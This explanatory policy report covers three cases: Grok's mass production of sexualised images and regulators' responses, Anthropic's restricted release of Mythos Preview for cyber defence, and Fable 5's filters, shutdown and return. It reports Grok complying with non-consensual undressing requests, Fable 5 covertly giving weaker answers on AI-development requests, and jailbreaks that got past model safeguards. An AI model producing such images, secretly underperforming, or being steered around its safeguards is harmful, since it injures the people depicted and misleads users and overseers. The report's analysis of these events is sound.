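The best-known estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, the campaign group that had tested GPT-5 the previous summer. The group took a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok made over 11 days, and used an AI tool to identify sexualised images. These made up about 65% of the sample, which implies about three million in total. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, which implies about 23,000 in total.

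| Count | Dates | Images examined | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December–1 January | 20,000 | People in minimal attire | 53% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December–8 January | 20,000, chosen at random | Sexual poses, underwear, swimwear or sexual fluids | 65%, or 3 million |
| Conger and colleagues | 1–7 January | 525,000 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million over nine days |

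Sampling error hardly affects the estimate of three million, because a sample of 20,000 images is large enough to estimate a 65% share well. It matters more for the estimate of images showing children, which is based on only 101 images in the sample. Even if the Center classified every image correctly, that count is consistent with a true total of about 19,000 to 28,000.

The definitions are a larger source of uncertainty. The Center counted photorealistic images of anyone in swimwear, and it didn't look at the requests. Its total therefore includes some images that people made of themselves and some of people who don't exist, as Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* explains. Three million is a reasonable estimate of sexualised images but not of victims or of images made without consent.

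People repeating the figure for children have also made it sound more certain than it is. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. But 23,000 is the middle of a range, and some pictures of a child in a bikini may not meet the legal definition. In a sample of 20,000 images, Bouchaud checked by hand those of people who looked 18 or younger and found 30 of girls and young women in minimal attire. At that rate, 4.6 million images would include about 7,000, which is still appalling for a feature that was a few weeks old. Most of Bouchaud's sample predates the surge, and it wasn't strictly random, so the Center's estimate is probably the better guide to January.

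Hourly counts vary too. The researcher Genevieve Oh found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour during one day in early January, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). The Center's total works out to about 11,400 an hour. The detection company Copyleaks reported about one non-consensual image a minute, or 60 an hour, on 31 December. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* calls that estimate conservative. Copyleaks counted only the images in the stream it was watching, at the very start of the surge.

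None of these disputes affects the case for testing the feature first. About half of the images in Bouchaud's sample showed someone in minimal attire, so a few days of testing with a small group of ordinary users would very probably have revealed the problem.

### Paying users only

On 8 or 9 January (reports differ), X restricted image generation through Grok's public account to paying subscribers. The number of images fell sharply. AI Forensics found that verified users had made 22% of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. If those users kept making images at the same rate, the restriction would have cut the total by about 78% without stopping any of their requests. X called the restriction an extra layer of protection, while AI Forensics objected that the company was making money from it instead of removing the capability.

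People could also get around the limit by using Grok's own app and website, which still produced sexual images, often much more explicit than those from its account on X. xAI had introduced a "Spicy Mode" for adult content on the app and website in August 2025.

### A block on editing real people

On 14 January X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit images to put real people in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. The Washington Times (2026) noted reports the next day that the block was not yet working. Conger and colleagues found that over the following week Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

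The limits reduced the problem on X. In AI Forensics' samples, the share of images showing people in minimal attire fell from around half in late December to under 10% on 13–14 January. Most of this drop came before the announcement, so X may have added filters earlier, or the subscription rule may have changed who was requesting images. If the share had been 10% throughout the nine-day surge, Grok would have posted roughly 1.8 million fewer of these images.

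Grok still produced sexualized images in private use after the new curbs. Nine reporters tested it for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), sometimes warning it that the person in the photograph did not consent. Grok complied with 45 of 55 prompts in the first round and 29 of 43 in the second. The reporters chose prompts to probe its limits, so these are not rates for ordinary use, but telling Grok that someone has refused consent is about as clear a signal as a user could give.

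Fontana and colleagues provide the best evidence on X itself after the limits. Between 19 February and 27 March they collected two million public conversations with Grok and were able to examine 50,041 in which it had made an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these as containing intimate images of real people, and a human reviewer confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the 50,041. This share can't be compared with the Center's 65%, because Fontana and colleagues counted only explicit requests for intimate images that Grok fulfilled. They also had no sample from before the limits.

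The breakdown suggests that X had blocked certain garments more effectively than sexualised edits in general. In December, "bikini" was among the most common words in requests. By the spring, only 5% of the confirmed cases involved swimwear, while 54% involved a sexualised outfit, such as a bunny suit, and 42% involved removing clothes or exposing more skin. Nearly a quarter of the targets appeared to be private individuals, though the model used to sort them often failed to distinguish private people from content creators.

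The 1,526 cases came from 839 people, and nine of those people accounted for a fifth of the cases. Suspending each person after their first confirmed case would have prevented up to 45% of the cases in the sample, assuming no one opened a new account. X had said that it permanently suspends people who make illegal content. To do this fairly, X would need human reviewers, since more than 40% of the model's flags were wrong.

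### Blocks by country, and images already posted

X also said on 14 January that it would "geoblock" images of people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing in places where such images are illegal. According to Channels TV's *Musk's Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash* (2026), this was to cover all users of Grok and X. Neither AI Forensics nor Fontana and colleagues separated users by country, so their figures don't show whether the geoblock worked. A geoblock also depends on where the user is, so it doesn't stop someone in a place without such a law from undressing a photograph of a woman in London.

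Limiting new images does not remove those already posted. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still on X, and some pictures remained available at their direct addresses after X had removed the posts. In an earlier audit cited by Fontana and colleagues, X quickly removed intimate images reported as copyright violations, but within three weeks it had removed none of those reported as non-consensual nudity.

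### X's defence, and free expression

xAI first answered press questions with the words "legacy media lies", according to Associated Press' *X says Grok, Musk's AI chatbot, is blocked from undressing images* (2026). On 3 January Musk said that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it. X later declared "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. Musk's position has some force, because the user chooses the victim and writes the request. But X's normal role is to host what others post, whereas here its own product made the image and published it.

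According to TechCentral.ie, Musk also defended Grok's adult setting by saying that it allowed only upper-body nudity, as R-rated American films do. The comparison works for invented characters but not for the women in these photographs, who, unlike film actors, had not agreed to appear.

The more serious free-expression objection is that a broad block also stops satire and people editing their own pictures. Politicians made up about 5% of the targets in the spring sample, and Donald Trump appeared in 20 conversations. A cartoon of a president in a silly costume deserves more protection than a sexual image of a classmate, but a filter may not reliably tell them apart. The block would probably affect few people editing their own pictures, since users presented themselves as the person in the picture in only 57 of the 1,526 cases. A rule based on consent would still allow those edits, though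 X would need some way to verify consent.

### What the authorities did

Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok by 12 January. A block quickly stops people in the country from using Grok to cause harm, but it also stops them from using it for fact-checking and general questions, which make up most of its public use. Other governments left the service running while they investigated.

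Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows the case still open in October, with no finding on whether X broke the law. By then Ofcom had set aside the part about children's access to pornography because X had fixed a fault in its age checks. It was concentrating on illegal content. Before Ofcom can fine X, it must send the company provisional findings and consider the reply. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of X's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

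The European Commission ordered X on 8 January to keep its documents about Grok until the end of 2026. On 26 January it opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The Commission does not appear to have published any findings on Grok. California's attorney general began investigating xAI on 14 January, the day X announced its block on editing real people.

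X introduced its main limits within about two weeks of the surge, while regulators were still opening their cases. The threat of penalties, the blocks in Asia and the bad publicity coincided, so nobody can say which led X to act. California's motor vehicle department, by contrast, could order Waymo off the freeways within a week. In Britain, only a court can order a site blocked, and Ofcom (2026) said in February that it was unlikely to seek such orders routinely because of their effect on free expression.

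Both regulators also faced a gap in the law. Ofcom said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service, because the Online Safety Act mostly covers material that users share with each other or find through search. The Digital Services Act did not cover Grok's own app and website either. A company could therefore tighten its limits on the social network and leave looser ones on its standalone app and website. Since 6 February, British law has made it a crime for a person to create or request such an image of someone without their consent.

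### The EU ban

The EU closed much of this gap by regulating the AI system itself, wherever its output appears. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), companies may not put a system on the EU market for the purpose of making such content or without reasonable safety measures to prevent it, and deployers (the people or organisations that use a system) may not use one to make it.

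The EU banned "nudifier" systems through a law meant mainly to simplify the AI Act. The Commission had proposed that law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 19 November 2025, before the Grok scandal. Members of the European Parliament backed adding the ban in March 2026. Negotiators agreed on the text in May, and it came into force on 27 July, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act’s clock and bans nudification tools* (2026). Using a bill that was already under way probably saved a good deal of time.

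The same amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems, which had been due to start on 2 August 2026. They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as education, employment and essential services, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. Europeans therefore got faster protection against fake intimate images but must wait longer for protection against faulty systems that help decide who gets a job or a benefit. The delay would probably cover a welfare model like Amsterdam's.

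The phrase "reasonable safety measures" matters most for Grok, because xAI did not build it solely to undress people. Regulators could compare Grok with rival tools that refused the same requests. By that standard, Grok's limits at launch would almost certainly have failed, and so would those that Reuters tested in private chats. The 3% rate on X in the spring is harder to judge, because no filter stops everything and nobody has published a comparable rate for another company's tool.

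Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, argue that the ban should also cover the misuse of open-weight models and "gateway" sites that link to nudifier apps. They searched 200 websites for all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 46 women and four men linked to deepfake pornography. Only eight, all women, appeared in manipulated images that were still online. Many of the others appeared on gateway pages, which put a politician's portrait or biography beside a link to an app that could make such images. The new rules also set no deadline for removing these images, whereas the United States and Britain now require platforms to take them down within 48 hours.

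## Claude Mythos Preview: access for vetted defenders first

xAI gave Grok's image editor to everyone on X and added most of the limits afterwards. Anthropic did the opposite with Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it announced on 7 April 2026 but declined to release to the public, because the model was unusually good at breaking into software. About 50 organisations got access instead, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had a similar tool.

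### What the model could do

Most programs contain flaws. To use one, an attacker needs an exploit, which is code that turns the flaw into a crash, a theft or control of the machine. Few people can write good exploits. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to look overnight for a way to take over a program remotely, and had a working exploit the next morning.

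Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model, could find flaws but rarely exploit them. Anthropic tested it and Mythos Preview on Firefox flaws that Mozilla had already fixed. Opus 4.6 wrote a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview wrote 181. In a test on about a thousand open-source projects, Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully updated programs and Opus 4.6 of none. A thousand search runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 in total and turned up several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that let anyone crash a machine remotely. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that the exploits worried Anthropic more than the flaw-finding did.

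Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model independently. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. A newer version finished it in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, but with so few attempts the difference could easily be chance. The newer version also finished a second simulation that no model had completed before.

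Nobody was defending these simulated networks, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

### The head-start argument

Defenders can use the same skills to repair software. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more than attackers in the long run, as they did from fuzzers, programs that feed software random input until it crashes. Fuzzers helped attackers find flaws, but they are now a standard part of defence. A developer with a good flaw-finding model can check new code before anyone uses it. The danger is greatest during the transition, while the world still runs on old code that nobody has checked this way. Defenders get the model first so that they can repair the most important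 old code before attackers can search it.

The head start helps only if the repairs reach users. Someone has to confirm each flaw, report it and write a patch, and then everyone who runs the software has to install it. Publishing a patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new code to work out what was wrong. In one of Anthropic's tests, a Mythos model took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a Windows flaw that was already public, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). If attackers have such a model, an organisation that takes a month to install updates is exposed for nearly all of that month. Releasing many new patches could therefore leave the slowest organisations worse off for a while.

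### Project Glasswing

The programme is called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model, donated $4 million to open-source security groups and promised to report publicly within 90 days.

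On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. Each new member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency were reportedly among those admitted, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

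Anthropic had reason to insist on security. On the day of the launch, members of a private online group reportedly used one member's Anthropic contractor credentials to reach Mythos Preview through an outside vendor. *What Is Claude Mythos and Why Is Anthropic Restricting Access?* (Urwin, 2026) adds that Anthropic found no evidence that they got beyond the vendor's systems. Each new partner is another place where such a leak can happen, so giving more defenders access makes the restriction harder to maintain.

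### OpenAI's version

Anthropic withheld a whole model, while OpenAI restricted parts of its models' behaviour. In April, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public with safeguards against dangerous security requests, which it relaxed for people it had vetted under its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. It was already expanding the programme that month to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*.

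OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the levels of access with a published flaw in a web framework. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses to write an exploit and offers to help check whether a system is affected. For a vetted defender, GPT-5.5 writes the exploit and a practice server to test it on, but won't run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered to a smaller group protecting critical infrastructure, will also build a tool to run the exploit against a live website. It is no more capable than GPT-5.5 but refuses fewer requests. From June, individuals using the most permissive models also had to protect their accounts against phishing.

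OpenAI's approach reaches far more defenders, including people who work alone, but it relies on safeguards to stop everyone else. In May, Anthropic held that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for a model like Mythos Preview. On 9 June, Anthropic released a filtered public version, Claude Fable 5.

### Ten thousand flaws, far fewer repairs

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update published on 22 May, reports that in the project's first weeks, its partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. Cloudflare, which runs much of the web's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

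The update doesn't give the number of the 10,000 flaws that partners had repaired. But companies can often fix their own code quickly. Customers of Claude Security, a scanning product that used a weaker public model at the time, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

Repairs were much slower in open-source software, which anyone can use and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned this software itself and paid outside firms to check the results. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for 2 November, covering Mythos Preview and its other models:

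| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without that review | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Known to be patched | 629 |

The reviewers confirmed 94% of what they checked, so false alarms were not the main problem. But maintainers had patched only 629 of the 5,087 flaws reported to them, or about one in eight. Even those patches don't guarantee safety, since many users may not have installed them. Up to 4,147 other confirmed flaws may still have been unreported.

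Timing explains part of the shortfall, because Anthropic sent many of its reports in the autumn. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted about 2,300 flaws that Anthropic had reported and not withdrawn by roughly the start of September. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws in that older group, nearly three-quarters of the group had no known fix two months later. The number of patches rose by about 100 a month over that period. At that rate, maintainers would need more than three years to clear the reports they already had. Anthropic warns that it probably misses some patches that maintainers release without an announcement, so the actual number of patches may be somewhat higher.

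Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, also found that the flaws were less serious than they first appeared. Where both ratings were available, Claude had rated 91.5% of findings high or critical, while the maintainers had rated only 51.3% that way. Anthropic's own figures show a similar pattern. In April its contractors agreed exactly with Claude's severity rating in 89% of 198 cases, but by May the reviewers had confirmed only 62% of a larger set as high or critical. Garrity also noticed that the dashboard listed 421 patched flaws at the time, while the detailed ledger showed 202.

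### The load on maintainers

The 5,087 reports went to 680 projects, an average of seven or eight each. A serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, so a project that handled that many serious reports one at a time would need about 15 weeks. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Others have had to handle reports from many AI tools at once. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used curl project, said in the spring that he was spending hours a day on them. He and Greg Kroah-Hartman, a Linux maintainer, had seen the reports change from obvious rubbish to real flaws, which take longer to deal with because maintainers can't safely ignore them.

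Anthropic's spending did not match this bottleneck very well. It offered up to 25 times as much in credits for using its model as it donated to open-source groups, although maintainers' time was scarce and model time was not. In August, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced another $35 million for open-source security, also in credits, this time with patching as one of the main aims. A model can draft a patch, but a maintainer still has to check that it works and doesn't break anything else, and credits don't pay for that time.

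### Whether the head start was long enough

On 2 June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. The first open-weight rival, Kimi K3, came sooner. In July it was still well behind the best models at writing exploits, but it completed AISI's 32-step attack once in ten attempts, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

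In mid-August the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with strong hacking skills, initially available only to trusted partners (*The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here*, 2026). By 29 September, Anthropic believed that models comparable to Mythos Preview had arrived. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, but US government testers had also examined the model and ranked it the most capable open-weight model for hacking. In November Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. It matched Claude Mythos 5, the June successor to Mythos Preview, on three simulated networks with stronger defences, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to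 Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

The first partners therefore had a little under six months from the public announcement, plus several weeks of earlier access for some. The organisations added in June had less than four months. Anthropic's disclosure policy allows up to 135 days between reporting a flaw and publishing its details, so that maintainers can write a patch and users can install it. Only flaws reported by about 17 May would have completed that process by 29 September. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported just 530 of its high- or critical-severity findings in open-source software, so the head start was too short for most of the others.

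The early-access period may have been long enough for big companies that repair their own products and update them automatically. But no one has shown that Glasswing reduced the number of successful attacks. In late October, people began using the name "Black October" for a rush of critical flaws, including one in the software platform GitLab. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) saw this as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise, but also thought the strain on emergency responders could mean that the system was working. A surge in disclosed flaws could come from attackers, defenders doing their job, or both.

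One way to test whether Glasswing prevented attacks would be to watch for attempts to exploit flaws that it found and maintainers fixed. Each attempt that fails against an updated machine is an attack the programme may have prevented. This would be more direct than comparing the first 50 partners with the 150 added in June. That comparison would be inconclusive because Anthropic chose the partners for their importance, and attackers probably target them for the same reason.

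### Who gets protected first

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes organisations lobbying Anthropic for two months to get access. A security firm with Mythos Preview could build products that a rival without it could not match, and Anthropic decided which firms had it. Influence seems to have helped, as Urwin notes reports that four more large American banks got access at the urging of US officials.

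Someone has to choose who gets access to a restricted release, but it doesn't have to be the company selling the model. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be the right one to do this work, but Anthropic was still making the decisions in November.

All eleven launch partners were American, and most were very large. Anthropic replies that their software is used everywhere, so fixing it also protects people outside the programme. This argument works well for browsers and operating systems but is weaker for a water company that depends on software written for it alone. The original partners were also bound by confidentiality agreements, and Anthropic told them only in May that they could share what they learned with outsiders, including smaller companies facing the same threats.

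### Whether Anthropic exaggerated the danger

Sam Altman called the limited release "fear-based marketing", although OpenAI was also limiting its most permissive security models to selected users. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier considers Glasswing brilliant publicity and rejects the common belief that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models. He also objects that Anthropic withholds the details and asks people to trust it.

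Schneier's doubts about flaw-finding have some support. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing also sharply increased spending, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with a similar budget. In curl, which other AI tools had already searched, Mythos Preview found only one real vulnerability, of low severity.

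The evidence on exploits is much stronger. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most measuring exploit-writing, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some early comparisons had found the two models roughly equal because they used an older version of Mythos Preview or tests that were too easy to show a difference. The public release of GPT-5.5 caused no obvious catastrophe, but it was a weaker model with safeguards, so its release is weak evidence about what would have followed an unrestricted release of Mythos Preview.

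Anthropic has a good reason to keep unpatched flaws secret, since publishing them would help attackers. As a partial substitute, it publishes a cryptographic hash of each finding, a fingerprint that lets outsiders check later that nobody has altered the text. This can prove that Anthropic had written up a flaw by a certain date, but not that the flaw was serious. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) accepted that calling a model too dangerous to release is good publicity, but thought that giving trusted teams more time justified the delay. That seems right given the exploit results, even though the delay achieved less than Anthropic hoped.

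### Applying for access

On 6 October Anthropic replaced most of this selection by invitation with an application process. Its Cyber Verification Program had previously relaxed the safeguards on less capable models for vetted security workers. It now also covers Mythos models and has three levels, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out:

| Level | Permitted work | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
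|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Investigating attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Organisations, up to 75 users | Two weeks, but running late |
| Specialized | Test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, up to 25 users | None |

Existing Glasswing members move to the Specialized level. Applicants prove their identity, describe their work and confirm that they have certain security controls, with stricter requirements at the higher levels. By default, Anthropic keeps records of how members use the models to look for misuse, though some customers are exempt. Extortion, mass destruction of data and several other activities remain forbidden at every level.

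The published criteria partly address the complaint about favouritism, and a volunteer maintainer can now apply on the same terms as anyone else. But Anthropic can still withdraw access at its sole discretion, and it reviews every Specialized application with the US government, which may worry applicants in other countries.

In November Anthropic made its newest restricted model, Claude Mythos 5.2, available through this programme and a separate Life Sciences Verification Program for biology researchers. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a starting price of $8 per million input tokens (the units of text a model reads), compared with $25 for Mythos Preview after the free credits ran out, so cost is less of a barrier for small teams than it was in April.

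Attackers can download Kimi K3.1 Pro without applying for access, so vetting users of Mythos 5.2 can deny them only the abilities that open-weight models lack. On one set of simulated attacks, Mythos 5 scored 36.7% in June and Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% in November. If the tasks stayed the same, vetted defenders again have a considerable advantage and another few months to use it.

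## Claude Fable 5: public release behind filters, a government-ordered shutdown and a return

Only people with a professional need can apply to use a Mythos model. For everyone else, Anthropic put the same kind of model behind filters and called it Claude Fable 5. The company released it on 9 June 2026, switched it off worldwide three days later because of a US government order, and brought it back on 1 July with stricter filters.

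### One model in two versions

Anthropic describes Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of one new model. Mythos 5 has some safeguards lifted and went only to a small number of trusted partners, starting with members of Project Glasswing. Fable 5 has safety classifiers for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (using a model's answers to train a rival model). At launch, when a classifier fired, the system notified the user and passed the request to Claude Opus 4.8. Axios reported that this weaker model could not complete the high-risk requests.

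According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model's cybersecurity filter blocks both plainly dangerous requests, such as one for a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as one to search software for flaws. As a safety margin, it also blocks a much wider range of probably harmless requests than Anthropic blocked for any earlier model.

The margin also limits the damage from jailbreaks. A user who gets slightly past the filter will usually reach only the harmless work in the margin, and Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them.

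Anthropic estimated that the filters would trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. This average doesn't show the large differences between users. If one session in 50 was about biology and nearly all of those triggered a filter, Fable 5 would be almost useless to biologists, but the overall figure could still be well under 5%. Andrej Karpathy, a prominent researcher who had just joined Anthropic, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

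Anthropic backed up the classifiers with other layers, including trained refusals and monitoring for patterns of misuse. It also began keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks, and admitted that this harmed its relations with customers. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations helped to attack the safeguards for thousands of hours in total. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that nobody found a universal jailbreak.

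That is good evidence that universal jailbreaks were hard to find, but public use soon exceeds any amount of testing. If 100,000 users each spent three minutes trying to get past the filters, their attempts would total 5,000 hours. Most would be less skilled than the professional testers, but they would try more varied approaches. Anthropic had warned at launch that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually.

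### The limit that users could not see

In a 319-page safety document, Anthropic described Fable 5 filters that notify the user, but one paragraph disclosed a filter that did not. When Fable 5 detected a request about cutting-edge AI development, such as building the systems used to train large models, it would give a deliberately weaker answer. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

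Researchers protested within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best tools in this way. Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, said the policy supported the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for AI research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same.

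Hiding a filter can make it harder to evade, because a rule-breaker who sees a block knows to rephrase the request and try again. But it also prevents honest users from reporting the filter's mistakes. A researcher could spend days on bad advice about training code without knowing that a classifier had caused it. People whose requests never triggered the filter would also have to wonder whether a poor answer was deliberate, so trust would suffer far beyond 0.03% of traffic.

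Anthropic reversed the policy the day after the launch and made the limit visible. A spokesperson apologised and said the company had "made the wrong tradeoff". Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the new filter. The change ended the secrecy but didn't resolve Howard's complaint, because Anthropic could still use the full model for work that it restricted for everyone else.

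### From Amazon's report to the shutdown

Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June about a report by its researchers, who had found a way past some of Fable 5's cybersecurity filters. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Amazon, which is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to Anthropic's models, declined to discuss the calls but said that governments often ask it about security risks.

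Officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and, without describing the threat, gave it 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Wall Street Journal reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was among the officials who had met Amazon's chief executive and that President Trump approved the decision, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*.

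The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any foreign person anywhere, including the company's own foreign employees, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An internet address can show roughly where someone is, but not their citizenship. Many people also reach Claude through other companies' software, where Anthropic may not know who they are. The order took effect at once, and by about 10 p.m. Anthropic had cut off everyone.

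On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. Some of Anthropic's other security partners, including foreign ones, were still waiting for Mythos 5 at that point.

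The order's terms fitted the problem badly. Whether a request to Fable 5 is dangerous doesn't depend on the sender's nationality. Mythos 5 had fewer cybersecurity filters by design, and its users were vetted defenders, so a way past Fable 5's filters gave them little they didn't already have. The order cut off their access to Mythos 5 for at least two weeks, during a head start that turned out to be less than six months long. They kept Mythos Preview, because the order didn't cover Anthropic's other models.

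### Was the bypass dangerous?

The government considered the technique a national security threat because officials reasoned that if American researchers could get past the filters within days, foreign adversaries could too. Officials told Axios that models from other companies did not pose the same threat because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said the government would not have issued the order if the company had fixed the problem or paused access itself.

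Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed nothing special. The Amazon researchers had used it to find several software flaws, and in one case Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws. All eight models Anthropic tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit.

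Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and once advised on an international export-control agreement, read the research, which Anthropic gave her. She told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with the report's contents. In her view, the researchers had got Fable 5 to do the ordinary defensive work of finding flaws, fixing them and testing the fixes. On 15 June she and dozens of other security experts called on the administration to "Free Fable", according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*.

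Their open letter made a broader claim than Anthropic did, arguing that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Anthropic still held that Mythos 5 was better at this than any other model, and argued only that the Amazon technique had not unlocked those abilities. Anthropic's position is easier to accept, because Mythos Preview had far outperformed other models at writing exploits in the spring.

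Anthropic's comparison shows that an attacker gained nothing from the outputs in Amazon's report, since weaker models could produce them too, but it doesn't by itself show what else the technique could have unlocked. Finding out would require trying the technique on tasks that Mythos 5 can do and Opus 4.8 can't. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such abilities, though it has an obvious interest in saying so. The government's letter gave no details to support the opposite view.

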